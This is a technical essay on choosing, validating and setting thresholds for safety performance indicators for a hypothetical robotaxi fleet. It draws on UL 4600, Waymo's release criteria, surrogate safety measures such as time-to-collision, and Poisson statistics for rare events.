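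Other chapters of the standard require a company to consider whether its SPIs need updating whenever it updates its software, and to record which version of the system each piece of SPI data came from. The hypothetical operator releases 26 versions a year, and pooling their data could make it hard to notice that one version brakes late. The standard grades its prompts from "mandatory" down to "recommended", and metrics for a company's safety culture are "highly recommended".

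UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria, so the developer chooses the indicators and their thresholds. Koopman describes the range of SPIs that the standard covers. Some measure outcomes for the whole vehicle, including collisions, near misses and traffic violations. Others show whether faults and hazards are as rare as the designers assumed, how well fallbacks work, and how often the vehicle meets something the designers did not foresee. In a talk to mine safety specialists about the standard, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) put much of this as questions: is the behaviour safe, are the assumptions in the safety case true, and do the field data look as expected?

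Testing assumptions is probably the least familiar of these uses. Koopman's example is a vehicle with two computers, either of which can drive if the other crashes. The design assumes one computer crash a year, but one of the computers is crashing every ten minutes. Passengers notice nothing, because the other computer takes over each time.

Suppose each taxi runs round the clock with two computers that fail independently and take 30 seconds to restart. If each computer crashes once a year, both will be down together about once in 500,000 years per taxi, or once in 500 years across 1,000 taxis. If one computer in each taxi instead crashes every ten minutes while the other still crashes once a year, the fleet will have about 100 double failures a year. An SPI that counts individual computer crashes would reveal the problem on the first day.

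### Working through the pedestrian claim

The operator's engineers derive each SPI from a claim, such as that the taxi detects a pedestrian at the crossing from at least 35 m away. They ask what observation would show the claim to be false. They then choose a metric and a measure of exposure, set a threshold, and name someone responsible for the result.

A pedestrian who was in plain view at 35 m but whom the taxi detected only when closer would count against the claim. If a taxi first detects someone at 25 m, software at the depot can trace that person back through the recording to find when they came into view. The engineers need a rule for people who were hidden, or someone who steps out from behind a parked van will count as a late detection. They should write the rule down before they see the results, because a generous definition of "hidden" could exclude most late detections.

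People whom the taxi never detects are harder to count, so Koopman suggests comparing sensors. If a taxi has three kinds of sensor and acts on the majority vote, engineers can count how often one sensor missed a pedestrian whom the other two saw. They can also test whether the sensors fail independently, as safety calculations often assume. If each sensor independently misses 1% of pedestrians, two or more will miss the same person about three times in 10,000. A much higher rate would mean that something, perhaps low sun or an unusual coat, makes several sensors miss the same person. The count can leave out cases where two sensors miss someone, because the majority vote is then that nobody is there, and the software may log the third sensor's correct detection as a false alarm. Reviewers therefore also need to check a sample of the logged false alarms.

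Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, work through a similar crossing example. They accept that a vehicle cannot measure its probability of missing a pedestrian while it drives, so they propose substitutes. One is the detector's uncertainty, which can be estimated, for instance, by running several versions of the detection model and measuring how much they disagree. Others are conditions known to affect perception, such as weather, time of day and speed. A detector can be confident and wrong, so the engineers would have to show that the substitute correlates with real misses.

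An indicator can also mislead if it uses the wrong measure of exposure. If the operator opened an airport route along a motorway, the fleet's mileage might double while the number of crossings stayed the same. Late detections per kilometre would then halve, even though the taxis were no better at detecting pedestrians. Late detections per 1,000 pedestrians would not change. The late-braking budget of one per 10,000 km is also based on distance, so the operator would have to recalculate it whenever the routes changed.

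The 4 m/s² in that indicator is the hardest braking that the wet road allowed. At 50 km/h, a taxi needs to brake at 3.4 m/s² to stop before the crossing if it detects a pedestrian at 35 m, and at 4.6 m/s² if it detects the pedestrian at 28 m. A late braking on a dry day would therefore have ended inside the crossing in the rain. The indicator thus has a causal link with the risk, which is one of the 30 criteria that RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, recommends for safety indicators at companies with major accident hazards.

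RIVM also suggests attaching a concrete action to an indicator, so it makes sense to name an owner with the authority to take that action. For an indicator of dirty lenses, the owner could be the depot manager, who can keep the taxis off the road until the lenses are cleaned, rather than a data analyst, who can only report the problem.

A first set of six SPIs for the operator might look like this. All the thresholds are illustrative.

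| Indicator | Claim it tests | Metric and exposure | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | The taxi yields to pedestrians at crossings | Contacts with pedestrians at crossings, regardless of fault | 1 per 100 million km | Head of safety |
| Late braking | The taxi brakes in time | Stops for a pedestrian that need more than 4 m/s² | 1 per 10,000 km | Head of motion planning |
| Misses by one sensor | The taxi detects pedestrians from at least 35 m | Pedestrians within 35 m whom one sensor missed and the others saw, for each sensor | 10 per 1,000 pedestrians | Head of perception |
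| ODD exits | The taxi stays within the conditions it was built for | Times a taxi was driving outside its ODD | 1 per 100,000 km | Head of operations |
| Remote assistance | Assistants give safe advice | Dangerous answers, from a reviewed sample | 1 per 10,000 requests | Head of remote assistance |
| Maintenance errors | Staff clean every lens each night | Taxis that leave with an uncleaned lens, from a test image | 5 per 1,000 departures | Depot manager |

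Only the crash indicator is lagging. The original pedestrian tree did not include the claims about the ODD, the assistants and the lenses, although its top claim depended on them. The engineers have to add these claims to the safety case before the metrics can count as SPIs, so deriving indicators has the useful side effect of filling gaps in the safety case.

The lens indicator uses a test image that each taxi takes as it leaves, because the cleaning log may be wrong. At the bad depot, where staff clean each car every third night, about 667 of every 1,000 departures would fail, against a limit of five. ODD exits are harder to count accurately, because a vehicle that does not detect that it has left its ODD will not log the exit. Koopman's example is a vehicle built for the Las Vegas desert on a day when it snows. The operator has to look for such cases in weather records and incident investigations.

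The crash indicator may go more than a year without changing. Herd and Heinemann suggest that engineers can give old results less weight while they wait for new ones.

### Waymo's release criteria

UL 4600 does not require a company to publish any of this. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, even the assessment report gives only the degree of conformance and leaves out the contents of the safety case. Waymo has nonetheless published the twelve criteria it uses to decide whether a new version of its system is ready for the road, in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes this as the first time any autonomous vehicle company has shared so much detail about its safety processes. Favarò and colleagues also note that Aurora, another developer, has shared the structure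 and topics of its safety case.

Several of the criteria would fit into the operator's table. Waymo uses real and simulated collisions and near collisions to predict collisions per million miles at each level of severity, and compares the predicted rates with those of human drivers. It sets target rates for improper stops and for "strandings", in which staff have to retrieve the vehicle. For selected traffic rules, it compares violations per mile, or the success rate per encounter, with a target. The criteria also include process counts. When a risk stays above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it, Waymo tracks whether they resolve it on time.

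Pedestrians come under a criterion for vulnerable road users, which also covers cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Waymo relies more on judgement here. Analysts gather notable events from all the other criteria, examine clusters of them and assess whether overall performance matches targets that depend on the context. This can catch a pattern that no single rate would show, but an outsider would find it much harder to repeat than a count of late braking events.

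Each criterion has an owner, who recommends targets and reports on every release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves the targets and the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to move a threshold after a disappointing result. The board can also approve a release with limits on mileage, cities or weather, or introduce it to the fleet in stages.

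Before Waymo releases a version, most of the criteria serve to predict how it will behave, so in the safety case they are closer to evidence than to SPIs. They serve as SPIs only if the company keeps comparing the same quantities with the same targets after launch. Waymo says that it continuously analyses performance data after deployment to validate its predictions, and one of the twelve criteria, field safety, covers continuous monitoring of the service.

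The other difference is that Favarò and colleagues say a single failing indicator seldom establishes an unreasonable level of risk, though single events have blocked or restricted deployments. This is compatible with Koopman and Kane's view that one violation is enough to falsify a claim. One violation is a good reason to reopen a claim, but whether to stop the fleet depends on what the engineers find and on how much of the argument rests on that claim.

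The paper, written entirely by Waymo staff, contains no numerical targets. It argues that industry and regulators must first agree on which metrics to use, and it refers readers to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some of its targets. An outsider can therefore learn from the criteria what Waymo measures, but not what result would make the company hold back a release.

### Who proposes the indicators

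Schubert and colleagues know of no published process by which companies choose their indicators. They developed their own process in autotech.agil, a German research project with about 40 partner institutions and four prototype vehicles. Safety engineers derive indicators from requirements, as in the pedestrian example, while the specialists who build each function derive them from the ways it can fail, such as glare from direct sun, an overheating processor, or dirt or a plastic bag over the lens. The operator needs both approaches because engineers who started from the pedestrian claim might never think of a lens-blockage warning. That warning would reveal the night shift's shortcut before anyone had analysed a late detection.

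Safety engineers want to trace each indicator to a requirement, while the system's architects need to know its format, timing and bandwidth. The specialists often saw indicators as extra work until someone explained their purpose. A coordinator merges duplicates and keeps a log of every proposed indicator with its description, unit, range of possible values and, preferably, uncertainty. If the vehicle's architecture cannot deliver a measurement, the team has to find another or do without that information.

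The process does not produce complete SPIs, because Schubert and colleagues leave thresholds out of its scope. They also designed it for vehicles that assess their own performance while driving, and leave fleet-wide monitoring to future work. Their log is best seen as a list of candidate SPIs, and an operator would still have to select the ones that can falsify a claim.

### Common errors

Companies tend to count what is easy to count, such as disengagements during road tests, when the safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Koopman regards this count as raw data, since a disengagement can have many causes. He would have engineers analyse each one and count the "surprises", meaning situations missing from the requirements or the ODD description. This takes much more work, but it gives an estimate of how often the vehicles will encounter something unforeseen after launch.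 It works only if people actively look for surprises, including harmless ones.

Incomplete data can have the same effect as a badly chosen metric. H2tools, a site on hydrogen safety, describes a plant whose maintenance indicator looked good until an audit found that it left out data from several sources, and that performance was much poorer once those data were included. The omission was an innocent mistake, and nobody had questioned the good result. Targets can also distort a count. Aviation guidance reproduced by Uniting Aviation warns that a maximum number of safety reports may discourage staff from reporting, while a minimum may lead them to report trivial matters. If the operator set a maximum for reports of dirty lenses, staff might just report fewer of them.

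Gaps in coverage are harder to notice, because nothing on the chart looks wrong. Ratiu and colleagues accept that a safety case is too large for every claim to have an SPI, so engineers must choose which claims get one, and they can choose badly. The six indicators in the table leave out one of the three sub-claims in the original pedestrian tree, that the taxi predicts whether a pedestrian will step into the road. In a method Koopman describes, the software saves its prediction, waits up to about a second and compares it with where the person went. Engineers then count each error larger than a set bound. The operator should add this count as a seventh SPI.

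A claim may also be missing from the safety case. Koopman and Widen (2024) discuss reports of robotaxis that obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, often without a crash. A vehicle that stops because it cannot handle a scene safely might block a fire engine. If the operator's claims cover only collisions, its indicators will record that stop as a success. Waymo's criterion for strandings and improper stops includes delays to other vehicles, so it could cover such a case, although the published wording does not specifically mention emergency vehicles.

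Counting only the crashes that were the vehicle's fault is a more defensible error. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) excludes collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the automated system cannot prevent. This is partly justified, because a crash in which a drunk driver hits a taxi waiting at a red light is little evidence of how the taxi drives. But someone has to decide which crashes the system could have prevented, and usually the company has the data and an interest in the answer. The comparison with human drivers is also fair only if the human figures exclude the same kinds of crash.

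Counting only the crashes for which the taxi was legally at fault would be even worse. Suppose the fleet has 30 crashes in a year, and in 18 of them another car ran into the back of a taxi. The police would normally blame the driver behind. If 14 of the 18 happened because the taxi braked hard after mistaking something harmless, such as a pattern of cracks in the road, for an obstacle, leaving out the rear-end crashes would hide the fleet's most common failure. The operator should count every crash and record who was to blame in a separate column. Good driving includes coping with other people's mistakes. Waymo tests for this before release by simulating conflicts that other road users start and comparing its system with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver.

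## Choosing early-warning indicators and testing whether they predict harm

Only one of the operator's seven indicators measures harm. The other six work as early warnings only if they predict harm. If they don't, the operator could spend years reducing a number that has little to do with crashes.

### More data, but data about what?

Perren and colleagues, at the British research company TRL, calculated how long it would take to prove safety using deaths alone. Britain's urban roads have 4.84 deaths per billion vehicle miles. Automated vehicles would have to drive about 612 million miles (985 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, which would take the researchers' hypothetical fleet more than 13 years. A much more dangerous fleet could be identified sooner, so the researchers would still count crashes.

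Precursors are far more common than crashes. According to an NHTSA report, there are roughly 10 to 15 near-crashes for every crash. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) found hard braking on 18 times as many road segments as had reported crashes.

*Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* points out that researchers use different criteria for a near-crash, so the same recordings yield different counts. One set of criteria it lists starts at 1.5 m/s² of braking combined with 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, while the operator's threshold for late braking is 4 m/s².

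An early-warning indicator must be related to harm as well as frequent. Taxis stop at red lights much more often than they crash, but counting those stops wouldn't help measure safety. Li and colleagues cite two conditions that earlier researchers set for treating near-crashes as substitutes for crashes. The two should have similar causes, and where one is frequent the other should be too.

### What the main measures calculate

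Researchers call these substitutes surrogate safety measures. Suppose a taxi is driving at v = 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) behind a van travelling at u = 10 m/s, with a gap of D = 12 m between their bumpers.

**Time-to-collision (TTC)** is the time until the two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed:

TTC = D / (v − u) = 12 / 4 = 3 s

Time-to-collision (TTC) is infinite when the vehicle in front is moving at least as fast as the one behind. A taxi driving two metres behind a van on a motorway, at the same speed, therefore has an infinite TTC until the van brakes.

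**Distance headway** is the distance from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, although some authors use the term for the gap alone. If the van's length is L = 5 m:

h = D + L = 17 m

This leaves out speed altogether, so 17 m counts the same in a car park as on a motorway.

**Required deceleration** is the steady braking that would just avoid a collision if the van kept its speed:

a = (v − u)² / 2D = 16 / 24 = 0.67 m/s²

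The operator's late-braking indicator uses this formula with u = 0, after subtracting the distance the taxi covers before it starts to brake. Some papers leave out the 2, which doubles the result, so engineers should check a paper's formula before using its threshold. Like TTC, this measure assumes that the van will not brake.

**A safe-distance rule** drops that assumption. It gives the gap the taxi needs in order to stop behind the van if the van brakes hard:

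d = vρ + v²/2b − u²/2B

Here ρ is the taxi's response time, b is the braking the taxi can rely on, and B is the hardest the van might brake. With ρ = 0.5 s, b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 7 + 24.5 − 6.25, or about 25 m. The taxi has only 12 m, so it is in breach. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the best-known rule of this kind, also allows for the following car accelerating during its response time. The number of breaches depends heavily on the values chosen for ρ, b and B. It also rises whenever other drivers cut in, so Perren and colleagues would record who caused each breach, how large it was and how quickly the gap recovered.

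The measures can give conflicting results for the same scene. The table compares the van at 10 m/s with a van that matches the taxi's speed. The gap is 12 m in both cases.

| Measure | Van at 10 m/s | Van at 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 3 s | Infinite |
| Distance headway | 17 m | 17 m |
| Required deceleration | 0.67 m/s² | 0 |
| Shortfall from the safe distance | 13 m | 7 m |

An engineer who looked only at TTC would see no problem in the right-hand column, even though the safe-distance rule is breached. Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about what the van will do. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics* (2023) compared metrics on ordinary motorway driving and on recordings of collisions and near misses, and found no dominant consensus among them.

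All four measures suit one vehicle following another, so they are not much help at a pedestrian crossing. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and concluded that no single measure is valid everywhere. For paths that cross, engineers can extend TTC to two dimensions or use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there. If a taxi reaches a spot 1.2 seconds after a pedestrian leaves it, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. It can be measured only once the encounter is over, which is too late to trigger the brakes, but this doesn't matter for an SPI. A bigger problem is that a taxi that waited for the pedestrian and then set off promptly can have the same post-encroachment time as one that never detected her.

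Counting **traffic-rule violations** requires no assumptions about future motion. The rate is the number of violations divided by the number of opportunities, so a fleet that runs 12 of the 3 million red lights it meets has a rate of 4 per million. But a taxi that fails to see a stop sign will not log a violation, and Perren and colleagues suspect that vehicles cannot detect some of their own infractions. Some violations are also the right thing to do, such as making room for an ambulance, and a taxi can hit someone without breaking any rule.

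### The European Commission's test on human driving

In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of leading safety performance indicators (SPIs) to the UN group that drafts rules for automated driving. The Commission also wants the rules to include leading SPIs. The test used data from SHRP2, an American study that recorded ordinary people's driving with cameras, radar and other sensors. The study covered about 35 million vehicle miles and 5.4 million trips, according to an *Overview* of it.

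According to GlobalAutoRegs, researchers tested time-based and distance-based indicators on the Commission's dataset, which contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision (TTC).

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well an indicator separates two groups as its threshold moves. Suppose three drivers who were about to crash had headways of 8, 11 and 30 m, and three who were driving normally had headways of 20, 45 and 60 m. Flagging headways below 15 m catches two of the three crashes and raises no false alarms. Flagging headways below 35 m catches all three crashes but also flags one of the normal drivers. The curve plots the share of crashes caught against the share of normal drivers flagged, for every possible threshold.

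The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on the indicator than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. The example has nine such pairs, and the crash has the shorter headway in eight of them, so the area is 8/9, or 0.89. An indicator that is no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

An area under the curve of 0.883 is a good result. The cruder measure did better, possibly because TTC gives no warning about a driver who follows too closely at a constant speed. But the area under the curve doesn't set a threshold or account for how rare crashes are. An indicator with an area of 0.883 might, at one threshold, catch 80% of crashes and flag 20% of normal driving. The *Overview* counts 1,541 crashes in the 5.4 million trips. If each trip counted as one piece of driving, that threshold would flag about 1,230 trips with crashes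 and 1.08 million without, so only about one flagged trip in 900 would involve a crash.

An operator that counts events across a fleet can tolerate many false alarms because it is looking for changes in the rate. But if nearly all the flagged events are harmless, a change in the rate may only reflect a change in harmless driving. For example, the count could double if taxis began to queue slightly closer together in slow traffic.

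### Separating crashes is easier than forecasting them

Testing these measures on crashes is circular if engineers take the measurements too late. Two vehicles that collide have a time to collision (TTC) of zero and no gap between them at impact, so any measure of closeness will identify crashes if it is taken near enough to that moment. Engineers need to test whether earlier measurements predict the crash.

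An indicator's rate also has to track the crash rate. For example, fleet A might have 100 close approaches and one crash per million kilometres, while fleet B has 50 close approaches and two crashes because its taxis respond worse once they are in danger. If every crash in both fleets begins with a close approach, time to collision could separate crashes from normal driving equally well in each. But ranking the fleets by close approaches would wrongly make fleet B look safer.

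The drivers in SHRP2 were also human, and some leading metrics may apply differently to an ADS, according to Traffic Technology Today. A person who nearly crashes may have been tired or looking at a phone. An ADS does neither, but it may fail to recognise someone with an umbrella at dusk. In the worst case, the taxi never detects the pedestrian, so its log contains no short TTC or late braking before the impact.

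Some evidence supports using near-crashes as substitutes for crashes when studying human drivers. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, a Virginia Tech study, rated near-crashes by severity and compared them with crashes and with normal driving. It found that near-crashes of high or moderate severity can inform models of crash risk. Operators therefore have reason to have people review and grade their near-crashes, since a raw count may consist mostly of minor ones.

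An SPI can be useful without forecasting crashes. Detection at 28 m disproves the claim of detection at 35 m, regardless of the crash figures. The operator needs a statistical link to harm when it wants to claim, for example, that fewer close approaches this quarter mean fewer injuries next year.

### Hard braking as a test case

Li and colleagues looked for such a link by comparing hard-braking events from cars using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The braking events mostly reflect how human drivers behave. The regression controlled for traffic volume, road type, ramps and the number of lanes.

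Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, and both results were statistically significant. But the coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and only 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the hard-braking rate is associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. An operator that calibrated its indicator in one state and used it in the other would badly misjudge how much a change in braking mattered.

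The study is better evidence about roads than about drivers. The braking data came from a recent month and the crashes from several earlier years, so, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can only detect factors that stay fairly stable, such as road layout and local driving habits. Their case study is a short stretch of Californian freeway where traffic joining at one ramp crosses traffic leaving at the next. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the average for the state's freeways. The operator could use this kind of data to choose which junctions to watch, but not to predict whether next month's software will crash more often than this month's.

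### TRL's choice for Britain

In 2022, Perren and colleagues had to recommend indicators before Britain had a fleet to test them on. They considered 15 leading SPIs, from harsh acceleration to passengers' feelings of safety, and rated each high, medium or low on eight criteria. These included its expected correlation with harm, whether anyone could set a meaningful threshold for it, and whether comparable data existed for human drivers.

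They ended up with two lists. The ideal list assumes that researchers have established the links with harm and that all the data are available. It contains:

- closeness to other road users (TTC, safe-distance breaches and post-encroachment time)
- correct detection of objects and instructions
- proper responses to events
- a combined score for "roadcraft"
- disengagements
- speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes)
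- traffic offences

The list for immediate use drops detection, which is hard to measure, along with proper responses and roadcraft. The measures anyone can collect straight away therefore don't cover detection failures, which matter most at the depot with dirty lenses. For lagging SPIs, Perren and colleagues recommend collisions by severity, passenger injuries and other realised hazards such as fires.

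They acknowledge that the link between the leading SPIs and risk was "yet to be established", and nobody could establish it before deployment. They chose the measures because similar ones correlate with safety in human drivers, or because an automated vehicle plainly needs the ability being measured.

They also describe a way to test an indicator once data are available, which is to have reviewers examine the events that triggered it. If 10% were collisions, 60% were clearly dangerous and 30% were false alarms, the indicator has detected seven times as many relevant events as a count of collisions would. If the 90% that weren't collisions were all false alarms, it has added nothing. This is a sensible filter that the operator could start using within weeks. It shows whether an indicator detects events that reviewers consider dangerous, but not whether the rate of those events predicts the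 crash rate.

### What driverless fleets have added

Research published in 2025 and 2026 has begun to use data from automated vehicles. Salah and colleagues describe work by Anis and others, who estimated short-term crash risk from trajectories that automated vehicles had recorded, including near misses between vehicles and roadside infrastructure. Anis's team used extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. The method estimates the risk of rare events, such as crashes, from less extreme events that happen more often, such as near misses.

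In a simple version, an analyst takes the lowest TTC recorded each day at one junction and fits a curve to those values. The chance that the lowest TTC on a given day reaches zero, meaning a crash, is:

P = 1 − exp(−(1 + ξm/s)^(−1/ξ))

In this formula, m is a typical daily low, s is the spread and ξ describes how quickly the tail of the curve falls off. If m is 2 seconds, s is 0.4 seconds and ξ is −0.1, P is about 0.001, or one crash in 1,000 days. If ξ is almost zero, P is about 0.0067, or one crash in 150 days. A small difference in the shape of the tail, which the data may not be able to determine, changes the forecast nearly sevenfold.

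This approach has an advantage over an area under the curve because it predicts a number of crashes, which someone can later compare with the actual number. But it assumes that crashes are more extreme near misses, and a taxi that fails to detect a pedestrian may have had no similar near misses beforehand. These studies also mainly estimate the risk on particular roads, so they don't show that a fleet's indicator predicts its own crashes.

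That test is now possible, at least for the largest operator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's figure of 170.7 million miles (275 million km) without a human driver by the end of 2025, enough to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers in detail. An analyst could divide this driving by city and software version, and check whether a higher rate of close approaches in one period was followed by more crashes in the next. The indicator should also predict crashes better than assuming that next period's crash rate will be the same as this period's.

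An outsider would need counts of both close approaches and crashes to test whether close approaches predict harm, and such monitoring is still at an early stage. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* described the assessment of automated vehicles in use as conceptual and not yet operational. After its SHRP2 analysis, the European Commission plans to add more datasets and collect data in the field. I would therefore treat most leading indicators for driverless fleets as plausible but unproven predictors of harm.

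### How a good indicator goes bad

An indicator that once predicted crashes can stop predicting them. The best-known reason is that engineers start tuning the vehicle to score well on it.

Suppose the operator uses the brake log to count stops harder than 4 m/s² as late braking, and managers want the count to fall. An engineer limits braking for pedestrians to 3.9 m/s², and the count drops to zero. But a taxi that detects a pedestrian at 28 m needs 4.6 m/s² to stop before the crossing. With the new limit, it takes nearly 32 m and stops almost 4 m past the edge of the crossing. The operator can avoid this particular problem by basing the count on the deceleration each stop needed, as the indicator was meant to do, instead of the deceleration the taxi used.

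This can happen without anyone cheating. Salah and colleagues review control systems that use surrogate safety measures to limit the paths a vehicle may choose. If the planning software must keep time-to-collision (TTC) above 2 s and the safety performance indicator (SPI) counts the times it falls below 2 s, the SPI mostly measures whether the planner follows its own rule. Both also rely on the same perception system, so if that system misses an object, neither accounts for it. It helps to keep some indicators out of the planner's objectives and to calculate them from a separate source where possible, such as a roadside sensor or human review of recordings.

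A software change can accidentally break the link between an indicator and harm. TTC depends on the closing speed, which the vehicle has to estimate from noisy measurements. In the example with the van, the true closing speed is 4 m/s, and an error of up to 1 m/s either way gives a TTC anywhere from 2.4 to 4 s. If a new release smooths these estimates more heavily, fewer readings will fall below a threshold of 2.5 s, and the chart will look better even though the taxis drive as before. Salah and colleagues note that a perception system can do well on standard detection tests and still produce tracks too unstable for judging conflicts. Engineers can catch this by running the old and new software on the same recordings and comparing the counts.

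### Recalibrating against harm

A more general remedy is to keep checking the leading indicator against lagging results. Suppose the fleet records 6,000 close approaches in its first year and 60 contacts of any kind, including scraped bumpers, or one contact per 100 close approaches. In the second year, after a change to the planner, the fleet drives the same distance and records 3,000 close approaches. At the old ratio, the operator should expect 30 contacts.

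If the operator then counts 57, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The indicator has halved while harm has hardly changed, so a close approach now carries about twice the risk it did. The operator should lower the threshold to match, or find out which contacts no longer begin with a close approach and replace the indicator. Until then, it should not present the fall in close approaches as a safety improvement.

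With smaller numbers the check is much weaker. If the operator expected three contacts and counted five, it could not tell whether the ratio had changed, because a fleet with an unchanged ratio would have five or more about 18% of the time. The operator therefore has good reason to include minor contacts in the lagging data. Insurance claims can also help, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes researchers already using them to compare Waymo's vehicles with human drivers. Perren and colleagues suggest that minor collisions give some idea of how often to expect serious ones, but that link also needs checking, because scraping a bumper while parking has little in common with hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h.

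The operator hopes collisions with pedestrians at crossings will always be too rare to use for recalibrating its indicators. It can still test whether the earlier events that lead to a collision are linked, without waiting for one. Late detections should lead to more stops inside the crossing, and the fleet will have enough of both to compare after each release. If a new version halves late detections but the taxis stop inside the crossing as often as before, engineers can investigate why.

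## Setting thresholds when serious events are rare

The operator's thresholds so far are round numbers, with one contact with a pedestrian at a crossing allowed per 100 million km and one late braking per 10,000 km. In a real safety case, engineers have to show where such numbers come from and decide how many events in a day or a year should start an investigation. This is hardest for serious events because they are rare.

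### From a risk target to a budget

Suppose the operator's board sets an overall target of five serious events per 100 million km, counting crashes that seriously injure someone and any contact with a pedestrian. Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with a serious injury or death, in the cities where it operates, at 0.21 per million miles, or about 13 per 100 million km. The board's target is well under half of that, but how far below the human rate it should be is a policy question that calculation can't settle.

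The engineers then divide the five among kinds of event. They might allow two for collisions with other vehicles, one for pedestrians at crossings, one for other pedestrians and cyclists, and one for everything else, including crashes nobody has thought of. Basing these shares on human crash statistics can mislead, because driverless vehicles may have a different mix of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving between 2021 and 2024. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and single-vehicle crashes made up at most 56% as large a share. A budget copied from the human mix would therefore allow too many crashes of those types and too few of others.

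The crossing budget must also be consistent with the late-braking budget. At one late braking per 10,000 km, the fleet may brake late 10,000 times in 100 million km, but it may have only one contact in that distance. So at most one late braking in 10,000 may end in a contact. If half the contacts involve a pedestrian whom the taxi never detected and so never braked for, the limit is one in 20,000. The engineers should state this ratio as a claim in the safety case, because the late-braking threshold can't be justified without it.

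### A worked method from aviation

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) works through the same steps for an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to follow the painted centreline. The harm is running off the side of the runway. Aviation regulators usually express acceptable risk as a target level of safety, the highest acceptable probability of a harm per unit of exposure. In the example, the target is a probability of one in a million per taxi operation, which Denney and Pai turn into an indicator by restating it as a count of no more than one overrun in a million operations.

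They then derive indicators for particular conditions and for each barrier, meaning each safeguard between a cause and the harm. For example, they suppose that 10% of operations take place on a wet runway at dusk. For these conditions, they cut the exposure to 100,000 operations but leave the threshold at one overrun, which gives one scenario the whole budget. Ten equally common scenarios with this threshold would together allow ten overruns per million operations. An operator that splits a budget by weather or by city should check that the parts add up to the total.

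One of the barriers switches off the neural network when its position estimates go wrong. In 32 flight tests it failed eight times, which gives an estimated reliability of 75%. To be conservative, Denney and Pai add one standard deviation, which raises the figure to about 83%, and set a threshold of two failures in ten operations. This is stricter than it looks, because a barrier that works exactly 75% of the time has a 47% chance of failing three or more times in ten operations and raising a false alarm. The numbers are only illustrations, but a real threshold needs its false alarm rate checked in the same way before anyone relies on it.

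The method's main advantage is that it shows how a violation changes the overall risk. Suppose the airport wants aircraft off the runway sooner, so the operators let the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts. Measured against the original rule, the barrier now fails in four of ten operations. Adding these results to the tests gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. The four failures also mean that the markings were obscured more often than expected, so the estimate of how often this happens rises from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes, the calculated chance of an overrun rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations. The new risk is 1.49 times the approved risk, although it stays in the "low" category.

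If the operators then also relax the emergency braking, the chance rises to 24 per 100,000, or 15 times the approved level. The engineers can calculate this before any aircraft has run off the runway. This relaxation is practical drift, like that in the taxi depot, and the engineers can detect it only if they keep counting failures against the rule in the safety case rather than the relaxed one that staff now follow. Denney and Pai also suggest plotting the risk ratio over time, since a steady rise is a warning even while each value looks tolerable.

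### One event per 100 million km

The taxi fleet drives 73 million km a year, so a budget of one contact per 100 million km allows 0.73 a year on average. The actual count will be a whole number, and chance has a lot to do with which one. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k events when λ are expected:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

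With λ = 0.73, the first three probabilities are:

- P(0) = e^(−0.73) = 0.482
- P(1) = 0.73 × 0.482 = 0.352
- P(2) = 0.73² / 2 × 0.482 = 0.128

The chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.482, or 52%. Subtracting P(1) leaves 17% for two or more, and subtracting P(2) leaves 4% for three or more. The same steps give the figures for more dangerous fleets.

| Contacts in a year | On budget | Twice the budget | Five times the budget |
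|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 52% | 77% | 97% |
| At least 2 | 17% | 43% | 88% |
| At least 3 | 4% | 18% | 71% |

If an operator treated a single contact as proof of an excessive rate, it would be wrong about half the time when its fleet was exactly at its budgeted rate. If it waited for three contacts, it would seldom raise a false alarm, but it would miss a doubling of the risk in 82% of years. No threshold on this count both avoids false alarms and reliably detects a doubling. The sensible course is to investigate the cause of every contact and use the count only to judge the rate.

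A year without a contact is weak evidence that the true rate is within budget. To set an upper limit on that rate, engineers calculate the rate at which a year without a contact would happen only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−λ) = 0.05 gives λ = 3.0 events in 73 million km, or 4.1 per 100 million km. After such a year, the operator can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about four times the budget.

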